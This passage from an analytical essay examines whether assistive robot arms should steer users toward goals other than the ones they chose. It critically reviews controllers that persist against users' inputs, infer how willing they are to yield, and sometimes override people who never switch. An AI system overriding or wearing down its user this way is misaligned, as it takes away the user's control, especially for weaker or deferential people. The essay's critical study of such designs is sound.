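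The rule doesn't depend on how full the trays are, so if the robot had pushed toward a full tray, the simulated person would have come to want that one. The experiment's other simulated person, who adjusts their goal a little at a time to make the executed command more likely, has the same problem. The simulations therefore show that a robot can plan to change a goal if people respond to it in a certain way, but not that real people respond like this or that anyone whose goal changed would understand why the new tray was better.

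Tian and colleagues did run a study with people, but it measured influence on their understanding of a robot arm, not on their goals. Ten participants used hand gestures to guide the arm around four points on a table, and all of them knew which points to reach. The researchers had altered the arm so that it pulled to one side. With one version of the software, participants learned to correct for this on their own. With the other, the robot taught them by exaggerating the pull at first, using a learning model trained on data from 12 other people. Participants' commands were significantly closer to the best possible ones when the robot taught them.

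The participants did not notice the benefit. Their ratings of their own performance and of how well they understood the arm did not differ significantly between the two versions. Tian and colleagues suggest that the sessions may have been too short for people to feel a difference. If people can also miss a change in their goals, asking them afterwards whether a robot influenced them will not be a reliable test.

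### Steering within a safety limit

Safety seems to offer a stronger reason to steer, since a collision can hurt someone who only wanted a mug. Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024), in *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, studied a simulated person and robot arm reaching for objects on the same table. A reach-avoid game is a calculation of whether the robot can reach a target without entering a forbidden state, whatever the other player does. It gives every state x a value:

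V(x) = max{ c(x), min{ d(x), min over u_R of max over u_H of V(next x) } }

Here c(x) is above zero when the arms collide, and d(x) is zero or less when the robot has reached an object. If there is a collision, V is above zero. Otherwise, V is zero or less if the robot has reached an object, or if it has a move that keeps V at zero or less even after the person's worst response. The robot is safe as long as it stays in states where V is zero or less.

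Assuming that a person will do everything possible to cause a collision is very pessimistic, and it makes the robot hang back. Pandya and colleagues' controller, SLIDE, considers only the responses that a prediction model rates as likely given the robot's plan. Suppose the model predicts that if the robot reaches for a bottle, the person will turn to a mug. The robot then doesn't have to guard against the person reaching for the bottle, so it can go ahead. In one run, the simulated person switched from a blue bottle to a yellow mug after 1.2 seconds, which cleared the robot's path.

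In this approach, the robot steers the person so that it can finish its own task sooner, and safety only limits how it may do so. *I've Changed My Mind* describes this as guiding people toward safer goals, which is misleading. Over 1,000 simulated trials, SLIDE had 19 collisions, compared with 15 for a similar controller that ignored its own influence on the person and 14 for one that planned for the worst case. The differences are small, but there is no sign that steering made the person safer. The robot arm was also the source of the danger, and it could have avoided most collisions by waiting.

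A designer could use the same mathematics to protect the person from other hazards. If c(x) were above zero whenever the person's hand touched a hot pan, the robot would plan its movements to keep their hand away from the pan. This would steer the person for their own safety, but Pandya and colleagues do not test it.

*I've Changed My Mind* also objects that methods for influencing goals assume people are uncertain and receptive, and so fail when people are confident about what they want. SLIDE handles confident people better than this suggests. When the researchers replaced the simulated person with one who never changed their goal, the collision rate stayed about the same. In one example, the robot tried to influence the person for a few steps, then backed off and took a different bottle. SLIDE did worse with a simulated person who always chose the goal the robot seemed to be pursuing,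 with collisions in 3.8% of trials.

### Offering a safer goal

A robot can also propose a different goal and leave the decision to the person. Jeong, Chen and Bajcsy (2024), in *Robots that Suggest Safe Alternatives*, start from the way a friend who can't reach a mug on the top shelf might offer a cup from a lower one. Before moving, their simulated robot estimates whether it can safely do what the person asked. If it can't, it looks for the most similar goal that it can carry out:

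suggested goal = argmin over g of difference(g, requested goal), subject to V(g) ≤ 0

V again stands for what the robot can achieve without failing. If someone asks for a red bowl that the arm would probably fail to grasp, the robot might offer a brown one instead. The robot starts only if the person accepts.

Which objects count as similar depends on why the person wanted the red bowl. A brown bowl is a good substitute for eating soup, but someone sorting the kitchen by colour would presumably prefer a red mug. Jeong and colleagues asked 20 people from robotics labs which substitutes they would accept for each purpose. A method that compared written descriptions of the objects matched their answers only about 2% of the time when replacing the red bowl for someone having soup. Asking a language model which object was closest, given the person's purpose, worked much better. But 35% of participants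 would accept neither substitute for a red mug when having soup, so even a well-informed suggestion can be unwelcome.

This is a good way to correct how someone pursues a goal, because the person learns that the plan has a problem and can refuse the alternative. But it depends on the robot's estimate of its own abilities. In test cases close to the limit of what the arm could do, the software wrongly predicted failure about 13% of the time. The robot would then have offered a different bowl when it could have fetched the one the person asked for.

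### Nudges toward health and kindness

The arguments so far concern goals that will fail or cause an injury, but Borenstein and Arkin consider robots that nudge people toward better habits or better treatment of others. They point out that people are forgetful, distracted and sometimes irrational, and that many employees miss out on employer contributions because they never enrol in a retirement plan. A robot could have more influence than a phone because it shares a room with its user and can gesture, move closer or touch them. It might tap a parent on the shoulder when a child has been watching television alone for a long time. It might smile when children share their toys and look disappointed when they don't, or suggest volunteering for a literacy campaign when its owner has a free afternoon.

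Borenstein and Arkin think there is a plausible case for nudging people for their own good, but they leave open whether nudging them for the good of others is acceptable. A designer would have to choose a moral theory for the robot to promote, and moral theories conflict. Borenstein and Arkin use John Rawls's theory of justice only as an illustration. It allows inequalities only if they benefit everyone, especially the worst off. They also consider the charge of moral paternalism, which means protecting people from becoming morally worse. But the owner can switch the robot off, so its influence is easier to reverse than that of some biomedical attempts to improve people's morals.

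How defensible a robot's nudges are depends largely on who turns them on. Borenstein and Arkin describe robots that nudge only if the user has chosen it, robots that nudge until the user stops them, and robots whose nudging the user cannot stop. Someone who chooses reminders to give to charity already wants to be more generous. This makes the nudges much easier to defend, but it also means the robot isn't giving them a new goal. If nudging is the default, many users will leave it on out of inertia, so the designer cannot treat that as agreement.

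*Robotic Nudges for Moral Improvement through Stoic Practice* (2019) proposes a less direct approach, in which robots would nudge people toward contemplative exercises from Stoic philosophy. Over time, these exercises could help people extend their concern to more people. A person would have many chances to stop before their character changed, but someone who took up the exercises to feel calmer might not have agreed to that change.

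### What coaching robots have changed

Coaching robots put some of these ideas into practice. *Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 39 studies of robots that encourage healthy behaviour. Twenty-two targeted physical activity, mostly light exercise such as arm movements or squats, and nine targeted diet. The robots commonly gave feedback, instructions or suggestions, such as telling someone it would be a good idea to drink some water.

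The review included studies that measured only motivation, so the number of studies does not show how often people changed their behavior. It also left out robotic eating aids and most robot arms because it covered robots that influence people socially. The omission matters because a person can ignore a talking robot and still pour their own water, while the user of an assistive arm may need its help to drink.

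In *Will People Enjoy a Robot Trainer?*, Du, Grannen and colleagues (2026) had ten people, most of whom did not run regularly, follow a four-legged robot called Snoopie around a track. The robot first adjusted its speed to find a pace that suited the runner. It then led them through four 30-second intervals, alternating between half a metre per second faster and slower than that pace. Runners kept to the planned speeds 60.6% more closely with Snoopie than with a smartwatch, and their speed was 45.9% more consistent. They also enjoyed running with Snoopie more.

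This is good evidence that a robot's movement can change how people act, but not that it can steer their goals, because the participants had agreed to follow the intervals and the robot helped them do it. To show a change of goal, the researchers would have had to find out whether people chose to run more often afterwards than similar people who had not trained with the robot. One participant completed five longer sessions, covering 11 kilometres in total, but without a comparison we can't tell whether Snoopie made them want to run. Xu and colleagues note that changing health behaviour takes a long time and that people often relapse, so two minutes of intervals could not have shown whether the robot changed anyone's goals.

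### Correcting a means and replacing an end

The main objection to steering is that a good reason to correct someone's means does not justify replacing their ends. The tray example is persuasive because the person wants to put the object somewhere it will fit, but the robot's reward doesn't include that fact. It specifies only a target. A designer could change the target from the empty tray to one that suits the manufacturer, or to a diet the user has never wanted, and the robot would steer the person toward it in the same way.

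Tian and colleagues simulate a person whose reward changes, but they note in a footnote that one could also treat the reward as fixed and only the person's subgoals as changing. On that reading, a robot that moves someone from a full tray to an empty one is correcting the means to a goal the person already has. They add that robots will often not represent this hierarchy fully. Such a robot could replace the person's goal while following the same procedure it uses to correct a mistake.

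A more careful robot would estimate what the person wants the tray for. Suppose someone is taking a mug to a nearby tray that is almost full, and the robot assigns a probability of 0.7 to them wanting the mug out of the way and 0.3 to them wanting it within reach. A roomier tray on the far side of the table would be better by 5 units for getting the mug out of the way and worse by 4 for keeping it within reach. The average gain is 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 4 = 2.3, so a robot that maximised the average would steer them to the far tray. If its probabilities are accurate, it would work against the person's purpose three times in ten. A designer could instead let the robot steer only when the new goal is better for every purpose it considers likely. This would rule out the far tray, but would still allow steering away from a tray with no room.

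A supporter of steering could reply that people's ends are not fixed either. As Tian and colleagues point out, people sometimes like something only after trying it. Someone with no interest in cooking might come to love it after a robot arm has led them through cooking a few meals, and a robot that protected all their current ends would have kept them from finding out. But their approval afterwards is weak evidence that the robot was right, because the steering may also have produced the approval. The simulated person in the tray example comes to want whichever tray the arm keeps moving toward, and would have been just as happy with a full tray.

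## The case for steering only those who are willing or undecided

A robot that steers everyone will also steer people who know exactly what they want and have good reasons for wanting it. Under the middle view, the robot may lead only people who are willing to follow or have not yet settled on a goal, and it must comply with everyone else.

Supporters argue that an undecided person has no goal yet for the robot to displace. They say a willing person has one but gives it up easily, which suggests that the person didn't care much about it. Engineers have built a controller for each case, and both have to infer the person's state of mind from their hand movements.

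### Estimating who will follow

The controller for willing people comes from Nikolaidis and colleagues, whose robot assigns a higher value to one bottle than to the one its user is steering toward. They describe the user by a single number, α, called adaptability, which is the probability that the user switches to the robot's bottle when the two are pursuing different ones. It ranges from 0, for a user who never switches, to 1, for a user who switches at the first disagreement. The model keeps α fixed throughout the task and assumes that the user responds only to the robot's latest movement. That assumption was accurate enough for this task because most participants who changed bottles did so in reaction to what the robot had just done.

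People can follow the robot only if they can tell where it is going. If the arm moves right, the user will probably conclude that it is heading for the bottle on the right, but if it moves straight ahead, it could be heading for either bottle. At each step, the chance that the user switches to the robot's goal is therefore α multiplied by the probability that the user assigns to that goal. A user with α = 0.5 who is 80% sure that the robot is heading for the bottle on the right switches to it with probability 0.4.

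The robot has to infer both α and the user's goal, so it keeps a joint belief, which gives a probability to every combination of the two. With two bottles and five possible values of α, there are ten combinations. The belief has to be joint because one push of the joystick can be evidence about both. If the arm moves right and the user pushes left, the user may be refusing to switch, or may have wanted the bottle on the right all along and pushed the wrong way.

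A simplified example shows how the robot learns about α. Suppose the robot is certain the user wants the left bottle but moves clearly to the right, and the user's next push always reveals their goal. The robot starts by giving each value of α a probability of 0.2.

| Adaptability α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the push | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| After a push left | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
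| After a push right | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

A push left lowers the average estimate of α from 0.5 to 0.25, and a push right raises it to 0.75. Real joystick inputs are noisier, so one push would change the estimate less.

The robot has to disagree with people to find out whether they will follow, so even a user who would never switch meets some resistance before the robot complies. People can find this annoying. When Fu and colleagues compared their system with others, eight of the 12 participants ranked the same competing method last, and users complained that it "often resisted their inputs." That method was not testing anyone's willingness, but a user may not be able to tell its resistance from a test.

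### What it costs the robot to disagree

The robot receives a reward of 11 for reaching the better bottle and 10 for reaching the other. At each earlier step, it loses 0.32 if it is pursuing a different bottle from the user. Without this penalty, it would always go to the better bottle.

Suppose either bottle is five steps away, the user can tell where the robot is going, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones. If the robot complies from the start, it receives a reward of 10. If it persists with someone who never switches, it disagrees with them for all five steps and loses 5 × 0.32 = 1.6. The better bottle adds only 1, so the robot complies.

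With someone who switches with probability 0.5 at each step, the robot is certain to disagree on the first step, has a 0.5 chance of still disagreeing on the second, 0.25 on the third, and so on:

(1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625) × 0.32 ≈ 0.62

Persisting is now worth about 11 − 0.62 = 10.38, so the robot keeps heading for the better bottle. In this example the break-even α is about 0.24, so of the five values the robot considers, only α = 0 would make it comply. A person with α = 0.25 has nearly a one in three chance of still objecting on the fifth step, but persisting still has a slightly higher expected value than complying. The full controller can also give up partway through if the user keeps objecting.

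The controller can also override someone who will never switch. Three steps of disagreement reduce the reward by only 0.96, so a robot three steps from the better bottle gains by taking it, whatever the user does. Something like this happened in simulation when users with an adaptability of 0 started by moving straight ahead. Sometimes, by the time the robot had inferred that they were stubborn, it was so close to the better goal that it carried on. The middle view requires the robot to comply with such people, but this controller only penalizes it for not complying. A designer could get closer to the middle view by giving the robot the reward of 11 only if it believes that the user has switched.

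Nikolaidis and colleagues introduced the penalty to preserve trust, so they also weight it by the probability that the user assigns to each of the robot's possible goals. If moving straight ahead leaves the user thinking that the two bottles are equally likely goals, the expected penalty is 0.16 instead of 0.32. The robot therefore incurs a smaller expected penalty for disagreeing while its intentions are unclear, even though the user needs to know those intentions to object.

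A designer can produce any of the three views by changing the numbers. Fixing α at 0 and making the bottles equally valuable makes the robot defer, while fixing α at 1 or removing the penalty makes it always go to the better bottle. In the five-step example, a penalty of 0.1 would have nearly the same effect as no penalty, since the penalties would total only 0.5 even if the user never switched. The designer therefore decides how much a user's objection counts, which cannot be learned by watching the user.

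### Giving way is not the same as agreeing

Adaptability measures whether people switch, not why. A user might follow the arm to the right because they have noticed the left bottle is too heavy, are tired of pushing, assume the robot must know something, or think the joystick is broken. The robot's estimate of their adaptability, α, rises by the same amount in each case.

The problem gets worse when a robot persists. Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017), in *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, estimated people's adaptability as the number of times they switched divided by the number of times they disagreed with the robot. Someone who refuses three times and gives in on the fourth therefore has an adaptability of 0.25, but they could just as easily be unwilling and worn down. Because the model treats each disagreement as a new chance for the person to switch,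 a robot that uses it has a reason to keep trying.

The rule also makes the robot steer people most when they resist least. In the five-step example, persisting is worth 9.4 if the person never switches and 10.68 if the person always switches at once. Resisting an assistive arm takes physical effort, so a person with weak hands may give way sooner than a stronger person who cares less about the bottle. Someone used to carers making their decisions may not push back at all.

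*Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), an essay on informed consent and social robots, argues that people willingly hand decisions to robots out of trust and convenience, partly because a robot seems to be both a companion and an impartial calculator. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025), which draws on focus groups and expert opinion, reports the most worry about people who may not notice a robot's influence, such as children and the elderly. A robotic arm that treats a lack of resistance as willingness would steer these people freely.

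People also often go along with robots. In *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025), participants divided up resources and a talking robot suggested changes. They complied in 22 of 36 attempts. They moved 46% of the resources as it suggested when the robot was unclothed, but only 22% in a condition where it wore clothes. The study is too small to show that clothing matters, but if it does, compliance partly depends on things unrelated to whether a suggestion is good. In *NarraGuide* (2025), visitors who explored a museum remotely through a robot accepted its suggestions 2.9 times on average and rejected them 0.9 times. Little was at stake in either study, and a user who accepts a suggestion about an exhibit may still care which bottle an assistive robot arm picks up.

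A defender can reply that the rule is aimed at people who are nearly indifferent. If someone hardly minds which bottle goes first, a deferential robot gives them the worse one to satisfy a preference they barely have. A robot that steers everyone would take the left bottle away from people who insist on it. The middle view is meant to avoid both outcomes, and a person who holds out will usually get their way.

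Prior notice helps too. Before the experiment, Nikolaidis and colleagues told participants that the robot "has a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. A person who knows this and still goes along with the robot has agreed to more than someone who thinks the arm is obeying them. But the warning did not mention that the robot would estimate how easily each person gave in, or that it would persist longer with those who seemed likely to yield.

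The most promising reply is to let the user set the penalty with a dial, like the one Collier and colleagues used for the robot's share of control. Someone who welcomed the robot's judgment would turn the dial down, and someone who wanted the arm to behave like a hand would turn it up until the penalty kept the robot from ever disagreeing. Their consent would then rest on a choice they made before they were struggling with the arm.

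### Reading hesitation from movement

Pandya and colleagues instead make steering depend on indecision. Their robot normally minimises the courtesy cost, which discourages choices that would change the person's goal. If the person seems undecided, it tries to lead them to a goal that suits the team.

To detect indecision, the software adds a number, β, to the usual model of how people act:

P(input | g, β) ∝ exp(−β × cost of the input for g)

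When β is high, the person almost always does what best serves goal g, while at β = 0 their movements have nothing to do with g. The robot keeps a joint belief over the goal and β. If the most probable value of β is below some threshold for *every* goal on its list, the robot classifies the person as undecided.

In the earlier example, a person can only push left or right, and a push away from their goal costs 1.4 units more. They push toward their bottle with probability 0.8 if β = 1 and 0.5 if β = 0. Suppose they push left, right, left, right. If they want the left bottle, the probability of that sequence is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 ≈ 0.026 with β = 1, but 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.063 with β = 0. The numbers are the same if they want the right bottle, so a low β explains the pushes better for both goals and the robot flags hesitation. If the person wanted the left bottle and pushed left four times, the probability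 would be 0.41 with β = 1, so the robot would not flag hesitation.

The test distinguishes a person who is undecided from a robot that is unsure what the person wants. If both bottles lie ahead and someone moves straight toward the gap between them, the robot can't tell which one they want. But the movement is efficient for either bottle, so β stays high and the robot has no reason to think the person is undecided.

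Once it has flagged hesitation, the robot replaces the courtesy cost with an influence cost:

influence cost = robot's distance to its object + person's distance to the object they will probably choose

It uses its model of how people react to predict the person's choice. Here is an example with invented distances.

| Robot goes for | Person then probably takes | Robot's distance | Person's distance | Total |
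|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | Left bottle | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Left bottle | Mug | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Right bottle | Mug | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The robot goes for the mug, and the person ends up with the left bottle even though the mug was closer to them. The formula has no term for which object the person wants. It also counts a metre travelled by the person the same as a metre travelled by the robot, which would be inappropriate for someone who tires easily. In the user study, people and a virtual robot collected identical diamonds on a screen, so it made little difference who got which, but in a kitchen it would matter whether the person got the mug.

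Detecting that a person is undecided may not help the team much. Pandya and colleagues paired their switching robot with a simulated "uncertain" person who waited to see where the robot seemed to be going and then took the nearest other object. The pair reached 6.4 goals on average. The same simulated person reached 7.7 with a robot that always headed for its nearest object, because that robot committed at once and was easy to respond to. The switching robot did much better with a simulated person who never changed their goal, averaging 8.6 goals to the other robot's 3.2.

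The simulated person was unsure about the *robot's* plans, which is different from being unsure what you want. A robot can help someone who is waiting for it to go first by making a move, but if the person is still deciding between tea and coffee, its move may settle the choice before they have thought about it.

### When the person wants something else

Pandya and colleagues took their test of hesitation from *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), which interprets the same signal differently. In that paper's example, a person pushes a robot arm down because they want it to keep cups close to the table. The person knows what they want, but the robot has no way to represent distance from the table as something people care about, so none of the objectives it knows explains the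 push. It should conclude that its list of objectives is incomplete.

Pandya and colleagues assume that the person and the robot both know every possible goal, so indecision is the most likely explanation for hesitant movements. That assumption is reasonable in a game with three diamonds, but in a home, a person may be reaching for a glass that the robot has not noticed. If the robot mistakes their movements for hesitation, it will start leading them toward a bottle.

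Low confidence led Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, to the opposite response: their robot gives control back. It estimates β for each goal from how much extra cost the person's path has incurred compared with the best path to that goal. Leaving out a constant, the estimate is:

β = (number of steps × dimensions of movement) / (2 × extra cost)

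The person's share of control is 1/β, capped at 1. If someone has moved for ten steps in three dimensions at an extra cost of 3, β is 30/6 = 5, and the person has a fifth of the control. If the extra cost is 30, β is 0.5 and the person has full control. The robot can then ask for demonstrations of the new task and add it to its list.

In one study, 11 people used a simulated arm to reach a goal and make a pouring movement, neither of which the robot knew. They made smaller errors and pressed fewer keys with this method than with one that blended in help toward the most likely known goal. The blending robot tended to pull them toward a familiar goal near their path. After five demonstrations of each new task, the robot could assist with it.

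Poor motor control can produce the same signal. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that someone with extremely noisy inputs might seem to be doing something new when they are attempting a familiar task. A robot could mistake a severe tremor for indecision and steer the person away from a goal they had chosen, or mistake it for a new task and stop helping when they needed it. A designer could reduce the problem by measuring how each user normally moves and looking for departures from that, but neither experiment tried this.

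The opposite error is also possible. Bobu and colleagues point out that a robot may explain a person's movements fairly well even when its list of possible goals leaves out what the person wants. Pandya and colleagues' robot would then courteously accommodate the wrong goal.

The best defence of steering undecided people is that many of them want it. In interviews for *Relational Appliances*, people often said the refrigerator robot helped when they could not decide on a snack. But they could still take a different snack, whereas someone using an assistive arm may have no other way to reach a glass if the robot wrongly judges them to be undecided.

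Asking would show which of the two explanations is right. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) tests a robot that names the part of a task it does not understand and requests a demonstration. For example, it might need to learn how a laptop on the table should affect the way it moves a mug. The same approach could work when a person hesitates. A robot that asked "Is it one of these bottles?" would learn that the person wanted the glass before leading them away from it.

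### Telling people instead of pushing them

If a robot can ask, it can also give its reason for preferring the other bottle and let the person decide. A user who hears that the left bottle is too heavy can weigh that against their reasons for choosing it. The robot can then learn from their answer whether they are willing to switch, instead of guessing.

The table-carrying experiment in *Planning with Verbal Communication* compared speech with movement. Nikolaidis and colleagues recruited 151 people online to help a robot carry a table out of a room by choosing which way to turn it. The task went better if the robot faced the door, since its sensors could then detect the exit, but the starting position made the other direction look easier. One version of the robot could disagree only by trying to turn the table the other way. Another could also say "I think I know the best way of doing the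 task," and a third could give a command such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise."

| What the robot could do | Participants who switched |
|---|---|
| Move only | 60% |
| Move and claim to know best | 79% |
| Move and give a command | 100% |

The command worked significantly better than either alternative, and participants trusted the robot that gave it about as much as the silent one. Results for the robot that claimed to know best did not differ significantly from those for the silent robot. Some people resented the claim, and one wrote, "he thinks that he knows better than me." In a follow-up with 52 people, the robot said that it knew the best way, without adding "I think." This time 90% switched, again not a significant improvement, and several people still doubted the robot.

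Nikolaidis and colleagues call the robot's claim to know best an explanation of its actions, but the claim gives no reason that a person could check, and participants had no way to find out whether it was true. The researchers suggest that the robot could have said that it couldn't see the door. They contrast their result with a driving study in which people preferred warnings like "There is an obstacle ahead," which a driver can check by looking.

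The command gave no reason either, yet everyone obeyed it. Some participants later came up with their own explanations, such as that the robot "wanted to see the doorway," which was roughly right, or that turning was easier for them than for the robot. This obedience is a problem for anyone who hopes speech will leave the decision to the person. The robot also chose when to speak by predicting whether speaking would get people to switch, so its speech was another way of steering them.

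In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026), 25 people used a joystick-controlled robot arm to shelve groceries and sort recycling. The arm inferred which object they wanted and helped them reach it. In some conditions it also showed its guess on a tablet or spoke it through headphones, giving either only the most likely object or several objects with its confidence in each.

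All four kinds of feedback made the robot's guess match the assigned goal more of the time and change less often. But only one raised trust significantly, and only in the sorting task, where a single box drawn around the most likely object increased the average trust rating from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7. No one chose long spoken updates as their favourite for shelving and only 8% did for sorting. One participant found them so distracting that they couldn't concentrate.

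A robot that gave reasons would therefore have to keep them short or put them on a screen. The study does not show how people would respond to reasons, because the robot only displayed its guess about the user's goal and never argued for a different one. Since the experimenters assigned the goals, the study also can't show whether seeing the robot's guess would lead someone to adopt it. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) has a similar limitation. It tests a robot that communicates its intentions while people switch between pieces of stationery, but a recorded prompt tells them when to switch.

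A robot that waits to be asked for help may leave some people struggling. In *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots* (2025), 14 of 20 participants said they would rather ask a human for help than have one step in, even though they found asking difficult. They were more open to a robot that offered help unprompted, and 11 expected to find it useful, though they were describing their expectations rather than their experiences.

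Jeong and colleagues' robot, which offers a substitute when it can't fetch the requested bowl, comes closest to stating a problem and leaving the choice open. A good test of this approach would have the robot give a reason people can check, such as that the bottle is heavy, and make that reason false in some trials. The robot would be informing people's choice if they switched only when the bottle really was heavy, but steering them, as much as a robot that pushed the arm, if they switched just as often when it was light.

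## What deference costs in efficiency and what steering costs in trust

A robot that always defers will sometimes help people carry out poor plans, and one that always steers may push people until they stop trusting it. Few experiments have measured both the lost efficiency and the lost trust. The most direct comparison is the table-clearing study by Nikolaidis and colleagues.

### Three robots and two bottles

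The researchers gave each of 51 people one of three robots. A fixed robot always went to the bottle it rated higher, whatever the person did with the joystick. A following robot inferred which bottle the person wanted and helped with that one. An adaptive robot used the controller that persists with people who seem willing to switch. Participants said which bottle they wanted to pick up first, did the task three times, and then rated the robot on a five-point scale. The trust score combined ratings of only two statements, that the robot was trustworthy and that the participant trusted it "to do the right thing at the right time."

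The fixed robot performed best, followed by the adaptive robot and then the following robot. But people gave the following robot the highest trust ratings and the fixed robot the lowest. The adaptive robot's average trust rating was 3.94 out of 5, significantly higher than the fixed robot's but not significantly lower than the following robot's.

The adaptive robot changed what people did. Of the 16 people who used it, 12 guided it to its preferred bottle on at least one trial and 9 did so on the last, so three people tried that bottle and then went back to their own. Only two of the 17 people who used the following robot ever switched. Only one of the people who switched with the adaptive robot gave a reason unrelated to the robot's behavior.

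We can learn much less from the performance scores. Once a person had chosen a bottle, the researchers made the other one "better" by assigning it the reward of 11 instead of 10, regardless of what the bottles were like. The fixed robot scored 11 every time because it always went to that bottle. If the researchers had assigned the 11 to the bottle each person chose, the same movements would have put the following robot first and the fixed robot last. The study therefore shows that a robot can get people to give up their first choice, but not that they benefit from doing so.

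If one bottle really had been too heavy, trust would probably have changed too. Someone whose following robot dropped the heavy bottle might trust it less on the next trial, and someone with the fixed robot might forgive it for ignoring the joystick. The researchers assumed the robot was right when they scored its performance, but participants could not find this out before rating their trust.

The researchers report giving the "mind of its own" warning to people who used the adaptive and following robots, but not to people who used the fixed robot, which ignored inputs completely. Some of the fixed robot's low trust ratings may reflect surprise, or a belief that the joystick was broken, so the study can't show how much trust a robot would lose by openly overriding people.

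### What a small study can miss

The adaptive robot's trust ratings did not differ significantly from the following robot's. Steering people may not have reduced their trust, or the study may have been too small to detect a reduction.

The published figures give a rough idea of what this study could detect. The standard error of the adaptive robot's average trust rating was 0.18. Multiplying by the square root of 16, the number of people, gives a standard deviation of 0.72. If ratings of the following robot varied by about as much, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is:

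0.72 × √(1/16 + 1/17) ≈ 0.25

A difference usually has to be about twice its standard error to be significant, so if steering really lowered trust by half a point, a study of this size would miss it at least half the time. Half a point is a large loss on a scale that spans only four points.

Showing that people trust two robots equally takes a different test. The researchers would choose the largest difference they are willing to ignore, then collect enough ratings to rule out anything larger. If people do trust the robots equally, and the spread of ratings is the same, the study would need about 36 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a half-point difference, or about 140 per group for a quarter-point difference.

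### Collecting diamonds

Pandya and colleagues recruited 22 people, mostly with technical backgrounds, and analysed data from 21. Every participant used all three robots, which makes the ratings easier to compare. Participants played four 45-second games with each robot, collecting diamonds on a screen by moving a hand in front of a camera. The robots followed the same rules as in the simulations. One always went for its nearest diamond, the reactive one avoided the diamond the person seemed to want, and the switching one tried to lead people only when they hesitated.

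| | Nearest-diamond robot | Switching robot | Reactive robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamonds collected by person and robot | 18.9 | 17.1 | 15.2 |
| Average hesitation before reaching | 0.95 s | 0.87 s | 1.2 s |
| "It accounted for the goal I wanted" (1–5) | 2.1 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| "I often changed my goal because of it" (1–5) | 3.7 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Participants who ranked it first | 19% | 47% | 33% |
| Simulated runs in which the person changed goal | 61% | 18% | 42% |

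(The survey statements are paraphrased.)

Pairs with the reactive robot, which deferred to people, collected about a fifth fewer diamonds than pairs with the nearest-diamond robot, which ignored them. The switching robot closed about half of that gap, and all three pairwise differences were significant. Pandya and colleagues had not expected people to do so well with the nearest-diamond robot. They suggest that its movements were easy to predict, so people could quickly work around it, even if they did not necessarily enjoy doing so.

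People reported changing goals most often with the robot that did not try to influence them. It took the diamond it wanted, so people heading for the same one had to choose again. Their reports ranked the switching and reactive robots in the opposite order from the simulation.

Ten people ranked the switching robot first, seven chose the reactive robot and four chose the nearest-diamond robot. If people liked all three equally, a split at least this uneven would occur in roughly a quarter of such studies, so the rankings don't show a clear preference for the switching robot. There was also no significant difference in how easy people found the robots to work with. Pandya and colleagues asked people which robot they preferred, not which one they trusted.

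They treat hesitation as a sign of mental effort, so they count the switching robot's shorter hesitation times as an advantage. But a person may also hesitate less because the robot has left them less to decide. When the robot takes one of three diamonds, the person has only two to choose from. Shorter hesitation is good if people don't care which diamond they get, but it would be a poor measure of success for someone deciding what to eat.

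We also can't isolate the effect of leading undecided people from these results. The switching robot leads people when they hesitate, but it also differs from the reactive robot in how it avoids disturbing them, and either difference could explain the extra diamonds.

### Speed and the feeling of control

Robots can reduce people's feeling of control even when helping with the right goal. In a grasping study with ten people, Javdani and colleagues found that hindsight optimisation saved time but left people feeling less in control than a system that predicts a goal before helping. Participants tended to prefer the system that helped less, but the difference was not significant. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015), an earlier paper on the method, reports that users had mixed opinions and described a trade-off between keeping control and finishing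 quickly.

In a feeding study, 23 people without disabilities had the opposite preference, ranking hindsight optimisation above the less assistive shared system. A fully autonomous robot was even faster, but it ignored which bite of food the person had chosen. Its speed is a poor reason to override people, since a robot can always save time by not finding out what they want.

Task difficulty may explain some of these mixed preferences. In *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) had eight students guide a robot to one of two objects by moving their own bodies, which software tracked. Each student tried timid help, which increased with the robot's confidence about the goal but never took over completely, and aggressive help, which took over as soon as that confidence passed a threshold. The researchers also varied whether the object was easy to reach and whether the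 robot's initial guess was right.

When the object was hard to reach and the robot guessed right, every student finished faster with aggressive help. When the robot guessed wrong, timid help was faster on both easy and hard tasks. Aggressive help took 19.4 seconds longer on average across all tasks, but the researchers had made the robot guess wrong in half of them. They estimate that aggressive help would be faster overall if the robot guessed wrong less than 16% of the time.

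That threshold shows how much more a bad guess costs than a good one saves. If p is the probability of a wrong guess, L is the time aggressive help loses when the guess is wrong, and G is the time it gains when the guess is right, the two kinds of help are equally fast when:

p × L = (1 − p) × G

With p = 0.16, L/G is 0.84/0.16, or about 5, so each wrong guess wastes about five times as much time as a right guess saves. The exact ratio is uncertain because it comes from eight students, but a large penalty makes sense, since the person has to notice the mistake and fight the robot before starting toward the right object.

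Dragan and Srinivasa's robots did not steer on purpose. But a robot that pulls toward one bottle because it rates that bottle higher feels much the same to the user as one that has wrongly predicted the user wants it. A person who resists either robot loses time in the same way. A designer who wants to steer for efficiency has to count the time lost with people who resist as well as the time saved with people who follow.

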